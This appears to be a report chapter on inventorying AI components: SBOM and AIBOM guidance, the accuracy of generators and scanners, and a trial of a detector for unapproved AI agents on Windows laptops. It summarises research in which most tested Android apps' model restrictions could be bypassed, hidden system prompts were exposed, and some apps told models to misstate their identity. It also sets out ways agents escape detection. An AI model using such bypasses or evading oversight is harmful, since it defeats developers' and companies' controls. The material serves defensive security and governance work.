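Developers usually produce an SBOM with a generator, a program that reads a project's files and writes the list. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three widely used generators on the same 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. They compared each SBOM with the project's lockfile, in which an installation tool records the exact version of every package it selected. The generator cdxgen listed about 99% of the packages in both languages. Syft listed all the Rust packages but only 44% of the JavaScript packages, while Trivy listed 84% of the Rust packages and 33% of the JavaScript packages.

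Most of the gap in JavaScript arises because Syft and Trivy often exclude packages that developers need only while they write and test a program. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the finished program needs and none of the 4,930 development packages, so it covered 31% of the total. A customer who cares about the running program may prefer the shorter list, but someone investigating an attack on the developers' own tools would miss most of what matters. Readers can't assume that a Syft list omits development packages, because Syft included them in projects that used other installation tools.

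When Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs, which a reader could mistake for a sign that the product has no dependencies. Generators that rely on lockfiles often miss pre-trained models too. Yasmin and colleagues found that most projects named their models only in the source code, which these generators do not search. Tools that search the code can find some of these models.

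Wang and colleagues found even less agreement when they ran six generators on 3,287 projects in C/C++, Java and Python. The generators agreed on an average of 7.84% to 12.77% of packages, depending on the language. A year later, the generators still disagreed with each other and often with their own earlier versions.

Generators also tend to miss software that someone installed by hand. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,500 containers, in which 51% held at least one manually installed package and prominent generators missed 30% to 70% of these installations. A generator could easily miss the insurer's local search model in the same way, since it is a downloaded file that developers put in a container.

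### The current rules for ordinary software

The latest general guidance is the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it on 29 July with agencies from 13 other countries. It sets out 17 data fields and creates no legal duty.

US guidance from 2021 called for listing only top-level dependencies, the parts a product uses directly. The new version covers every layer. CISA wants customers to be able to rule out a newly reported flaw if the SBOM doesn't list the faulty part. That conclusion would often be unsafe today because the generators' lists differ so much.

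CISA also asks whoever writes an SBOM to state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. This would help the insurer tell a vendor that doesn't know its supplier's model from one that knows and won't say. However, an SBOM may leave out files that aren't code. CISA counts AI systems among a product's possible components, but a vendor might still treat a file of model weights as data and omit it. The guidance adds no fields for AI and refers readers to the G7's guide.

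From December 2027, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require makers of products with digital elements to draw up an SBOM. According to the wording on cyberresilienceact.eu, it must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", so a vendor could list the document reader and leave out the language model inside it. The maker need not publish the SBOM but must give it to the authorities that supervise products on the market if they make a reasoned request, according to the reference page *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*. A customer such as the insurer would have to negotiate access in its contract.

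### The seven clusters

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group lists 50 elements, sorted into seven "clusters". These are in addition to the elements in an ordinary SBOM. The working group wrote that they "are not mandatory" and create no requirements or standards.

| Cluster | Elements | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when and with which tool; a digital signature; how the parts depend on each other |
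| System level properties | 9 | The system's name, maker, version and components; how data moves between them; what happens to users' data; the intended area of use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, maker, licence and hash; its limitations; how its developer trained it and from which earlier models |
| Datasets properties | 10 | The name, content, origin, licence and sensitivity of the data used during a model's life |
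| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of its hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, and links to the security policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, and operating figures such as the time the system is available |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different code, so two people can check that their copies are identical by comparing codes.

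The elements cover a model's origins in much more detail than the inventory entries for the insurer's email classifier and document reader, but cover its use in less. No element records who at the customer's organisation can switch the model off, or which actions the model may take. The working group considered an element for a system's autonomy, which would have helped people judge how much damage a compromised system could do. It left the element out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy differently, for example through safety rules. If the document reader gained the ability to trigger payments, the insurer would have to record that itself.

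### Remote models, new versions and indirect dependencies

Five of the insurer's six components call their model over a network, but the guide barely mentions this arrangement, listing the APIs of external services only as an example of what to include in the description of data flow. The Models cluster covers models "used by the AI system", which clearly includes remote models. But the element for system components covers those "included in" the system, and a vendor could argue that a model on another company's computers isn't included, then disclose the connection without naming the model. The guide makes more sense if remote models should be listed in full, but vendors would have to choose to read it that way.

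The system, each model and the list itself all have their own version and date. If a provider doesn't give its model a version, the author of the list should write "unknown". The guide does not specify when to issue a new list. Under CISA's general guidance, every new version or update of the software should come with a new list, but a provider's unannounced change to a remote model would not lead to one.

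The guide also has no specific element for the rule a gateway uses to choose between models, though a careful author could describe the rule under data flow.

The guide handles indirect dependencies better. An author can record that one part includes another or is largely derived from another. The model description also covers lineage, meaning the earlier models from which the current one was made. In principle, the insurer could follow the chain from the case-management suite to the document reader, then to the language model inside it, and then to that model's predecessor.

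Each step depends on another company sharing its information. If the maker of the document reader refused, the suite's vendor could honestly write "unknown" for the model. The insurer would still learn that the document reader exists and who makes it.

### A record for the summariser

The table is a shortened record for the summariser in the invented insurer's case-management suite, with elements from the G7's guide. The model and dates are also invented. The last column lists the party that could supply each item from its own knowledge.

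| Field | Entry | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| System name | Claim summariser in the case-management suite | Insurer |
| System producer | The vendor of the suite | Insurer |
| Input and output | Claim files in, short summaries out | Insurer |
| Intended application area | Insurance claims | Insurer |
| System timestamp | 14 September 2026, when the vendor last updated the summariser | Vendor only |
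| Data flow | The suite sends the claim file to a provider's API and stores the reply | Vendor only |
| Security controls | The suite removes bank details before sending the file | Vendor only |
| Model name | Model M | Vendor only |
| Model version | The version dated May 2026, which the suite requests | Vendor only |
| Model producer | The provider that developed Model M | Vendor only |
| Model lineage | Developed from the provider's earlier Model L | Provider only |
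| Training method | Unknown to the vendor | Provider only |
| Training data | Unknown to the vendor | Provider only |
| Model hash | Unknown to the vendor | Provider only |

The insurer could fill in four of the 14 fields alone, but an adjuster could work out most of that information from the screen. The insurer most needs the six fields the vendor would fill in. If the provider announced that the May version of Model M sometimes drops the word "not" from summaries, the insurer could search the record for the model's name and version, find the summariser and warn adjusters to check the original files, instead of writing to its vendors and waiting for replies.

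The vendor should be able to fill in the model's name and version easily. If the suite calls the provider directly, its code has to specify a model in each request. A vendor that answers "unknown" either hasn't checked or gets the model through another supplier.

The provider's fields would matter more to a specialist investigating where a fault came from. A published hash would help little here, because neither the insurer nor the vendor has the model's file to compare with it. It would be useful for the local search model, because the insurer's developers have the weights and could check within minutes whether they match the original publisher's.

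To search records from many vendors at once, the insurer would need them in a common format. Two widely used formats are CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX added fields for models and data in version 1.5 in 2023, and SPDX followed in version 3.0 with separate profiles for AI models and datasets. Both can hold much of the information the G7's guide calls for, but software that fills in the fields is less developed. *AIGen* (Pepe and D'Amici, 2026) presents a generator for the SPDX profile and notes that practical tools of this kind are still scarce.

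### How complete the records are on Hugging Face

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of an AIBOM a generator can fill in from public information. They selected the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from the 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face, a website where developers download pre-trained models. About 84% of the selected models generate text. An OWASP generator read each model's page and files, wrote an AIBOM in CycloneDX format and scored its completeness out of 100.

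| Category | Points available | Average share of the points |
|---|---|---|
| Fields that the format requires, such as a serial number | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata, such as the supplier and main purpose | 20 | 40% |
| Basic information, such as name, version and licence | 20 | 82% |
| Model documentation, such as datasets and limitations | 30 | 20% |
| Links to code, papers and downloads | 10 | 68% |

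The average score was 54.31, after penalties for missing important fields, and all models scored between 46.6 and 68.7. Poorly documented models score higher than they should, because every record gets the full 20 points for required fields, such as the name of the format, that contain no information about the model.

A licence appeared in 73% of the records, a dataset in 39%, technical limitations in 17% and an assessment of safety risks in 10%. Almost all the records would have passed a customer's check for an empty description field, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

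Some of the gaps probably come from the generator. None of the records included the model's intended use, although at least one developer had very likely described it on the model's page. Erfan and colleagues acknowledged that the generator's limits may affect which fields appear. The score therefore depends on both the documentation and the generator, and developers may have documented more than it suggests.

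For the local search model, the insurer could expect an automatic record with a name, a version and probably a licence, but it would have to look for the model's limitations itself. The study doesn't cover models that customers can reach only through a provider's API, such as the one the summariser uses.

### Creating supply and demand

Allan Friedman, who led work on SBOMs at two US government agencies, doubts that the G7's guide will be enough to make AIBOMs common. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI 'ingredients list'*, Friedman praised the guide but objected to its title: "These aren't the minimum elements." Minimum elements would be fields that every list must include, whereas the guide offers a voluntary collection of useful fields.

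Friedman and Leiserson (2026) developed this criticism in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They argued that some of the G7's elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. One vendor could write a sentence and another with identical protection could write a 30-page document, and software could not compare the two.

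On the supply side, they want industry, researchers, government and civil society to agree on a shorter list. They suggest 21 fields as a starting point, 12 for datasets and nine for models. Their draft law would give an official 540 days to settle the minimum elements and another 180 days to get procurement rules changed to require an AIBOM in government contracts for AI systems.

Friedman and Leiserson's list has separate fields for a model's supplier, which is where a company obtained it, and its origin, the organisation that created it. This distinction would be useful to the insurer. When Verisk announced summaries of medical records, it named Amazon Bedrock but not the model. Bedrock would go in the supplier field, and the missing origin would be obvious.

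Even before there is agreement on the fields, customers and governments could require contractors to keep an internal inventory of everything in an AI system and to use it when someone reports a new risk. The payment card industry has a similar rule for software components. Friedman and Leiserson's sample clause covers "software, models, datasets, retrieval resources, tools, and services". "Services" would plainly include a model behind an API, a case the G7's guide leaves unclear.

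Friedman and Leiserson recommended building demand for AIBOMs while agreeing on their fields. If customers don't demand AIBOMs, the talks about fields could drag on as an academic exercise. But if customers demand them before the fields are agreed, each would invent its own form, much as the Pentagon's prime contractors did when they searched for Claude. A requirement to keep only an internal inventory also relies on the contractor's word that the inventory exists and is good enough.

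The US government has sent mixed signals about demand for SBOMs. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), makers of certain medical devices must submit an SBOM before selling them. But in January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew its government-wide rules on security declarations from software suppliers and left agencies to set requirements based on risk.

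### Objections to AIBOMs

Vendors may refuse to fill in an AIBOM because it would reveal trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson conceded that many of the largest model developers treat their training data and lineage as secret, so these fields will often be missing for the most widely used models. Similar concerns have weakened one US rule. When the Commerce Department restricted Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars, it planned to make companies file a software or hardware bill of materials. After companies objected that the information was sensitive, the department let them keep the documents and supply them on request, according to Morgan Lewis.

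An AIBOM doesn't have to contain secrets. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends identifying datasets by reference instead of including the raw data. Where even a reference would reveal too much, Friedman and Leiserson want the record to state that the information is missing. The argument for secrecy is also much weaker for a model's name than for its training data. A vendor that sends medical claims to another company's model should expect its customers to ask which model it is.

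The risk that a record goes stale is harder to address. CISA acknowledged that cloud software changes so often that issuing a new SBOM each time could overwhelm both vendor and customer, and suggested that customers could fetch a current list through an API. Morgan Lewis advised companies with higher-risk uses to consider contracts that require vendors to update the AIBOM when a model, dataset or component changes. These measures cover only changes that the vendor knows about. To find out when the provider changes the summariser's model, the vendor would need a promise of notice or would have to test the model's output regularly.

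Even a current record describes only what a system consists of. Dmitry Raidman of the security company Cybeats told CyberScoop that the G7's guide covers 80 to 90% of what is needed but doesn't deal adequately with what happens while a system runs. Friedman and Leiserson accepted the same limit for AIBOMs in general. An AI agent may start up, use several outside tools and disappear after finishing its task, and only a log made at the time would show which ones it used.

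The work involved is another concern. Daniel Bardenstein, whose company Manifest Cyber works on AIBOMs, told CyberScoop that organisations might not find the guide easy to implement. But the lack of a standard also creates work for vendors. If the suite's vendor has 200 customers and spends one working day on each customer's questionnaire, it spends 200 days in total. It could probably write and maintain one standard record in far less time. The amount of work also depends on how many fields customers demand. The insurer could do a great deal with just the model's name, version, producer and date of last change.

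A company might also collect hundreds of AIBOMs that nobody reads, and the Log4j review gives some reason to expect this. The usual reply is that people don't need to read them, because security software can compare them with databases of known flaws. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warned that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient without such tools. These tools work well for a code library, whose flaws usually have a public reference number and a list of affected versions. But they would find a fault in the summariser only if someone published it under the same model name and version as in the insurer's record.

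An organisation can test whether its records are usable before it needs them by picking a model once a year and timing how long staff take to list every product that uses it. If staff have to email the vendors to find out, the records haven't made the search any faster.

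## What scans of source code and apps find

An organisation can list some of its model components by running a scanner, a program that reads files and reports signs of a model, over its source code. The scanner works even if developers filled in no form and vendors supplied no bill of materials, but it covers only the code that the organisation holds.

### Four signs of a model

The most reliable sign of a language model is a file with one line that imports a library for working with models and another that calls a function from that library to load a model or send it a request. Researchers call such a pair a signature. Neither line is enough alone, because a developer may import a library and never use it, and many functions called "load" have nothing to do with models.

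The second sign is a model's name in the code or in a configuration file, where developers keep settings they want to change without editing the program.

The third is a provider's web address. Some programs contact a provider directly, without a special library, which leaves no import to find. This is common in phone apps. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (Hau, Hassan and Zhou, 2025) examined 132 open-source Android apps that used a provider's API and found that 87 called it with plain web requests.

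The fourth is a file of weights. Most formats for storing weights start with characteristic bytes, so a scanner can recognise the file even if someone has renamed it. AIROM (2026), an open-source scanner, reads only the beginning of the file to identify it and never runs the model.

A simple scanner could combine the four signs like this:

```
for each file:
    if it imports a known model library
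    and calls a function that loads or queries a model:
        report a component
        name = the model name given in the call, or "unknown"
    if it contains a known model name or provider address:
        report a possible component
    if its first bytes match a format for weights:
        report a stored model
merge the reports that concern the same component
```

Suppose the invented insurer's email classifier imports the provider's library, reads a model name from a settings file and passes it to the function that sends each email. The import and the call match the first rule, so the scanner reports a component. The call contains only a variable, so the scanner records the name as "unknown" until it finds a dated model name in the settings file. Unless it connects the two reports, it will list two components instead of one.

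The local search model is easier to identify because its code passes the model's name directly to the loading function. If the scan includes the container, the third rule also finds the weights. A program may load the same name twice, once for the model and once for its tokenizer, which splits text into pieces. The last line of the rule is therefore the hardest to write well, and a scanner that skips it will overcount.

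### Where the rule fails

Some programs put a model's name together while they run. If the email classifier added a customer's region to the name, or fetched the name from a database, no file would contain the full name. The scanner would find the call but couldn't identify the model. Banyongrakkul and colleagues warned that their method may also miss models whose names come from configuration files, start-up commands or user input, and models loaded from a local folder. Loading from a local folder is probably common in companies. Yasmin and colleagues found that developers often adapt pre-trained models, and a team that saves an adapted copy may load it from a folder with any name.

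How a scanner handles a model it can't identify depends on the scanner's purpose. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) searched public code for models to compare their licences, and discarded projects where it couldn't work out the model's name. That was sensible because comparing licences requires knowing the model. An inventory should keep such a component and record its model as "unknown", because someone still has to identify it.

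A scan finds less when requests go through a gateway. The letter-drafting function sends its requests to an address inside the company, which is not on any public list of providers. The insurer's developers may also have written a wrapper, a small piece of code that handles all calls to the gateway. Many teams do, according to the makers of Cisco's *AI BOM*, another open-source scanner. That scanner recognises a wrapper only after the team registers it by hand or tags it in the code. The insurer could add its gateway's address and wrapper to the rules in an afternoon. The scan would then find every program that uses them, but it wouldn't show which model answers the requests.

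The summariser and the document reader run on other companies' computers, so the insurer has no files to scan.

### Following 323 projects through 4,988 releases

A scan lists what it finds in the code on one day. Banyongrakkul and colleagues scanned open-source projects release by release to find out how such a list changes.

The researchers first compiled 355 signatures from 26 Python libraries, using Hugging Face's documentation. In June and July 2025, a text search of public code on GitHub found 730,891 files containing at least one signature, across 239,586 projects. The researchers removed tutorials and projects that were inactive or little used, analysed the structure of the remaining code and matched the names they found against an index of 1.8 million models. This left 4,067 projects with an identified model. Most of these lacked a regular, consistently numbered series of releases,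 so the final dataset contains 323 projects with 4,988 releases.

The researchers improved the scanner by adding a rule for each kind of false positive found in their hand check of 383 files and by making it follow names stored in variables. The new version produced 52% fewer false positives than the earlier scanner it was based on, and covered 64% more of the files that used a model. But they tested it on the same 383 files they had used to develop the new rules, so it may do less well on other files.

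For every release, the scanner counted how many times the code loaded each model. Suppose version 1.1.0 loads model A twice and model C once, and version 1.1.1 loads A once, no longer loads C, and loads two new models, D and E. The researchers would count two additions (D and E) and two removals (C and one of the loads of A). If a developer had replaced A with E in the same file and the same edit, and the code or the developer's notes confirmed that the swap was intentional, they would count that pair as a replacement instead.

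They compared 2,814 pairs of successive releases, leaving out the period before a project used any model.

| | Pre-trained models | Code libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Release pairs with a change | 406 (14%) | 1,073 (38%) |
| Individual changes | 1,426 | 14,413 |
| Additions | 89% | 38% |
| Removals | 8% | 23% |
| Replacements | 3% | 0.3% |
| Version updates | Not measurable | 39% |

Models therefore changed a little more than a third as often as libraries. The true difference is probably smaller, because the scanner detected version updates to libraries but not to models. More than 93% of models on Hugging Face have no version in their name, so new weights can appear under an old name without any change to the code that downloads them.

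The 89% also needs care because it includes first appearances, and a project has to add a model before it can remove one. The number of models a project ended up with is a better measure of accumulation. The researchers tracked 451 release lines, each a series of successive versions, because a project may maintain several at once. Models changed in 217 of these lines. By the end, 85 had more models than when they first adopted one, and 23 had fewer. The median growing line doubled its number of models, whereas the median growing line for libraries gained 29%. In 35 of the 85, developers never removed or replaced a model.

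Projects also added models faster as they aged. When the researchers divided each line's history into six equal parts, the first part contained 8% of the additions and the last 22.5%.

### What accumulation does to a list made once

Suppose a team scans a project when it has three models and records all of them correctly. If the project then adds three more and keeps the originals, the list's recall falls to 50%, although every entry is still correct. A manager who checks the entries one by one, as many banks ask managers to do, would find nothing wrong.

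The team also can't count on developers to announce new models. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found written documentation for 38% of model changes, compared with 67% of a sample of library changes. Only 17% of model removals were documented. Developers mostly recorded changes in notes to one another. Of the documents that mentioned a model change, only 17% were release notes, which a customer would read.

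An inventory can list too many models as well as too few. The researchers warned that references to a model may stay in settings or test files long after the program has stopped using it. They also found that developers often add models only for testing. Developers gave a reason for 328 of the changes, and cited a gap in testing for 107 of them. One project added several multilingual models to check how its software splits text in nine African languages. Such models belong in a separate part of an inventory, because they don't normally handle customers' data.

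The insurer could deal with most of this by scanning its code at every release. How much it would find is uncertain, since the study covers well-maintained open-source Python projects and downloadable models of all kinds, including image models. The study did not count calls to a provider's API, so it would have missed the email classifier. Models that a provider runs are easier to switch, so they may be replaced more often.

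### Models in Android apps

Outsiders can inspect some commercial software without the maker's help. An Android app is a file on the user's phone, so researchers can decompile it (turn it back into roughly readable code). They can also run it and watch what it sends over the network.

Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Scout*, collected apps by searching Google's app store for words such as "chatbot", following the store's suggestions of similar apps and reading news reports. They also trained a small language model to pick out likely apps from their descriptions, and checked by hand those with more than a million downloads. This gave them 181 apps that definitely used a language model.

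The researchers mainly studied security. In 127 of the 181 apps (70%), they could get around at least one restriction the developer had placed on the model, such as a limit on free questions or on topics. Some apps also exposed access credentials or the hidden instructions developers had written for the model. Such weaknesses can let strangers use a model at the developer's expense.

The researchers then built an automatic tool, also called LM-Scout, and ran it on 2,950 apps that had recent updates, more than 1,000 downloads and descriptions suggesting a language model. The tool first searched the decompiled code for the addresses of ten providers. If that didn't confirm a weakness, it opened the app, tapped through the screens to find the model, entered a question about the capitals of three countries and looked for the question and answer in the network traffic. It confirmed weaknesses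 in 120 apps, only about half of them through the code search alone. Many apps send questions to the developer's own server, which passes them on to the provider, so the provider's address isn't in the app. The insurer's gateway hides a model from a code scan in much the same way.

The 120 apps are only those whose weaknesses the tool could demonstrate, not all the apps that contain language models. When the tool failed, it was usually because it couldn't reach the right screen. After the researchers reached that screen by hand for 40 apps, the tool succeeded with 18 more.

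Several of these findings matter for inventories as well as for security. Two apps had hidden instructions telling the model to claim to be a more advanced version. One told the model to say it was GPT-4, although the app's requests named the cheaper GPT-3.5. An organisation that identifies models by asking chatbots may therefore record the wrong one. Two other apps were no longer in the store, but the servers connecting them to a model still worked. An organisation that removes an app from its inventory should also check that the server is off.

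The researchers also found 22 keyboard apps that depended on a language model indirectly, through the same development kit. The kit included access to the model, and the developers had copied the access key into their apps without realising what it unlocked.

### Estimating what a search missed

Hau and colleagues studied open-source Android apps, whose code they could read without decompiling it. They searched GitHub for projects with any of 33 keywords, such as "openai" and "claude", in their names, descriptions or discussions. After automatic filtering, they checked 518 English-language projects by hand. Of these, 132 used a language model, 340 did not, and 46 were unclear or fell into another category. Many of the 340 false positives came from model names that are also ordinary words, such as "palm", "falcon" and "orca".

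A second search looked for the same keywords in the code of projects labelled "android". It found 46 apps with language models, 17 of which the first search had missed. Together, the two searches found 149 apps.

The researchers did not calculate recall, but this overlap allows a rough estimate. The first search found 29 of the 46 apps in the second, or 63%. If that rate held for all such apps, there would be about 210 in total, and the two searches together would have missed about 60. The true total could well be higher, because both searches used the same keywords and would have missed the same unusual names. A company could make a better estimate by comparing a code scan with its network logs, since a component missing from one may well appear in the other.

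Of the 149 apps, 132 used only a provider's API and two ran a model only on the phone. Six displayed a provider's website inside the app, five used a model on a separate server, and four mixed several methods. OpenAI's models appeared in 111 apps. Most of the projects were small, and at least half had a single contributor. Chatbots made up 56%, so the sample provides little evidence about models that run unseen in office software.

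*LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few tests of recall for this kind of tool. Its program extracts library names, web addresses and other items from an Android app, and a language model judges from each name whether the item relates to AI. On a sample of 382 apps, the program's recall and precision (the share of its reports that were correct) both exceeded 90%.

That sample came from apps that an older, rule-based detector had already recognised as using AI, so the test leaves out any app the older detector had missed. There were probably many of these, because LLMAID identified 242% more AI apps than the older detector in a different set of 3,819 apps. LLMAID also looks for all kinds of AI, and more than half of the AI components it found were for analysing images, so its recall for language models alone could be higher or lower than its overall recall.

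### Scanners that organisations can use

AIROM can scan code in eight programming languages, as well as containers and the deployment files that tell servers what to run. For each model, it lists the file and line where it found the evidence, so a developer can check a report in seconds. It also gives a confidence score, such as 0.85 when a call names a provider's model. The scanner calculates this with a built-in formula, so the score is not a measured rate of correct reports.

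AIROM's developers ran the scanner on its own code and got 185 components, 180 of which were examples they had written to test it. AIROM now leaves such test material out of its main table but keeps it in the full record. The developers also disclosed that one feature of the previous version, for scanning Python programs packed into a single file, had not worked on any real program. Anyone who used it on such a program could have received an empty list and concluded that the program contained no AI.

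To keep track of models as they accumulate, a team can have AIROM compare the code before and after each proposed change and block the change if it adds a model that nobody has approved. Both scans must use the same rules. Otherwise, a model that only the newer rules detect would look like one that a developer had just added.

Version 1.10.0 of Cisco's *AI BOM*, from August 2026, combines 23 specialised scanners. It covers Python in most depth, and for other languages it relies on imports and model names written out in the code. A language model then confirms or removes every candidate and looks for components that the scanners missed. This may reduce false positives, but the insurer would have to add a language model to its systems to search for the others. The scanner would need its own inventory entry that records the data it receives, which may be the company's source code.

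Some tools with similar names don't search for models. The OWASP generator that Erfan and colleagues tested needs the name or address of a model on Hugging Face. AIGen, by Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, collects information about models that the user specifies. It takes facts such as training settings from MLflow, a program for recording machine-learning experiments, and can also use GitHub, Hugging Face and the data-science site Kaggle. If one source lacks an item, AIGen tries the next. It uses a language model to draft descriptions from code and documentation.

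The AIGen team tested AIGen on eight open-source projects, after adding MLflow to each. It filled in 124 fields, and the team rated 59% of them perfect and 32% good. Facts taken directly from MLflow and Kaggle were consistently right, but the language model sometimes produced false information or lost context in long files. These ratings don't show how many unlisted models AIGen would find, because its user has to supply the models.

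Neither AIROM's documentation nor Cisco's includes a measured recall. But Cisco provides a command for measuring precision and recall on users' own code, if they first list the components they know are there. The insurer could list the three that its developers built. If the scanner found the email classifier and the local search model but missed the letter-drafting function behind its wrapper, the command would report a recall of 67%. Recall across all six components in the claims system would be 33%.

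## A detector for AI agents on company laptops

A scan of company code can't find a program that an employee keeps on a private drive, like the insurer's nightly script. In November 2026, Canale and Soulis published Agent Detector, an open-source program that looks for such software, mainly AI agents, on Windows laptops. In an agent, a language model chooses an action, a tool on the computer carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Agents run with the rights of the person who starts them, so they can usually read that person's files, run commands and install more software.

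### Programs without an installer

A company's list of installed software will usually include a commercial agent. Claude Code left six kinds of evidence on the test laptop, including its program file, installation records, settings and history. Canale and Soulis also wrote their own agent, a short Python script. It left only two signs: it connected to Anthropic's API and started a shell (a program that runs typed commands). It had no installer and appeared in Windows only as Python running.

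Security products often recognise unknown malware by its behaviour. A detector could look for agents in the same way, but a lot of ordinary software behaves similarly. An agent connects to a remote service and runs commands between messages. When a programmer types "npm install", the computer also downloads packages from the internet and may run a script from each one.

### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if they start the same processes and connect in the same pattern but differ in identity, for example in the service they contact. One of their agents contacts Anthropic's API every five seconds and sends a command to a shell each time. Its twin is the same script but contacts PyPI, a public index of Python packages.

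Let β(p) be the behaviour of a program p, meaning its processes and connections but not the names of the software or the services it contacts. If a rule f uses only behaviour and β(a) = β(b), then f(a) = f(b). If a is an agent and b is its non-agent twin, the rule either flags both and raises a false alarm, or flags neither and misses the agent. Adjusting the rule can't help, because it still receives the same information about both programs.

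This is true by definition, so its practical importance depends on how many ordinary programs resemble agents. The researchers tested two rules. One flagged any program for running scripts, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The other applied the same test to every program. Both rules flagged all three twins in the trial, as well as npm install. On the researchers' own laptop, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and Windows Explorer. These everyday programs are better evidence than the twins, which the researchers had built to match their agents.

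More detailed behavioural rules might do better. Models often send their answers in small pieces, and an agent tends to run its next command soon after an answer ends. A rule based on this timing could distinguish many agents from ordinary scripts. Canale and Soulis did not test such a rule, so their results are evidence only against simple rules about processes and connections.

### How the detector combines evidence

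Agent Detector uses identity as well as behaviour to detect AI agents. Every hour, it compares information that Windows already keeps with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for AI services.

| Evidence | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Remote service | A connection to Anthropic's API | A program is contacting a model provider now |
| Configuration | A setting that redirects a program's requests to another address | The program may reach a model through an intermediary |
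| Installed software | An AI extension in a code editor | An agent is available, though perhaps unused |
| Execution history | Windows' record of recently run programs | A known tool ran in the past 30 days |

The first kind of evidence is the hardest to obtain because Windows lists each connection by its numerical address, which may belong to a content delivery network that also serves unrelated websites. The detector therefore checks the DNS cache, where Windows briefly stores the names it has looked up and their addresses. A few providers, including Anthropic, publish addresses that they use only for their API, so the detector doesn't need the cache to identify them.

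If a program is connected to a known AI service and has also started a shell, the detector reports a probable agent. A program with only the connection could be a simple chat tool, and one with only the shell could be npm install. Each report includes the evidence and a confidence level. The detector doesn't read prompts or documents, and it records whether an access key is present without storing the key.

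### The trial

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads. Most of the agents contacted real AI services with invalid keys, so the services rejected their requests without running a model. The AI components were a stand-in for software that runs a local model, an MCP server (a link to tools or data) and a program that queried a model but couldn't act. The harmless workloads were the three twins, five routine programming tasks and a script that had inherited an AI-related setting but didn't use it.

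The researchers ran every test five times with ordinary user rights. The table counts a program as flagged if the method flagged it in most runs.

| Method | Agents flagged (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | AI components flagged (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of known products | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural rule for script-running programs | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Behavioural rule for all programs | 10 | 4 | 1 |
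| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Agent Detector achieved its perfect score under favourable conditions. It scanned three times within about half a minute of each agent starting, whereas in normal use it scans once an hour. Even so, it found two of the agents in only three of the five runs. When the researchers repeated the trial with administrator rights, it missed one of those two every time. They had also corrected the detector after earlier versions failed some of the same tests, so its success on those tests is weak evidence of how it would handle new cases. The trial included only 12 agents, so the 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, from 74% to 100%.

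A separate experiment better reflects everyday use. One agent contacted a model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. The detector scanned 40 times at random intervals over about seven minutes and reported the agent in 15 scans (38%). The agent had an open connection during 18 of the scans, so the chance that a scan would detect it was close to the share of time it was connected.

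Agents that stay connected can be hard to find too, because Windows soon deletes the name of the service from its cache. In 12 tests with providers that share their addresses with other websites, the agents kept a connection open for six minutes. After 295 seconds, the detector could no longer link any of those connections to an AI service. An hourly scan would usually miss such an agent. Connections to Anthropic's dedicated addresses don't have this problem. A company that relied on the detector would therefore probably find a larger share of its Claude-based agents than of its other agents, and could wrongly conclude that its staff prefer Claude.

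Suppose the insurer's nightly script contacts Anthropic for ten minutes, always starting at the same time. The detector scans two minutes after the user logs on and then every hour. If the analyst stays logged on all month, the scan comes at the same minute of every hour and will find the script either every night or never. The insurer could avoid this by varying the scan times. If each hourly scan came at a random minute, the detector would have a one-in-six chance of finding the script on any given night, and a 97% chance of finding it at least once in 20 nights.

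The nightly script doesn't start a shell, so if it used a provider with shared addresses, the detector would report it only with low confidence and not alert the analyst.

Canale and Soulis list other gaps. The detector can miss agents that run very briefly, inside a virtual machine or through an intermediary it doesn't recognise. Agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud leave no trace on the laptop. The catalogue also goes out of date as products change. An earlier version reported leftovers of a GitHub tool that was not installed, because another GitHub product had begun to use the same folder. The trial used a single laptop, so it can't show how common unapproved agents are or how many false alarms a whole company would get. The researchers propose a field study to find out.

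### Informing employees instead of blocking agents

When the detector finds an unapproved agent with enough confidence, it opens a notice that names the tool and links to the company's AI policy. The employee has to tick a box confirming they have read and understood the policy. The notice returns at every scan that detects the agent, but the agent keeps running.

Canale and Soulis argue that blocking may push employees towards personal devices, where the company can't see what they use. They also think most people who use unapproved agents mean well and may not know a policy exists. Companies that want to block a program can use other tools to do it and rely on the detector for evidence.

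Microsoft (2026) announced in May that customers would be able to block common ways of running OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, on managed laptops. According to the deployment guidance that Canale and Soulis quote, "end users are not notified or affected" by Microsoft's scans for agents. The scans only look for supported products, so they miss a script that an analyst wrote. Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and type of agent once, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders on one user's laptop counts once. This is a sensible way to count installations, but Claude Code may be doing a different job in each folder.

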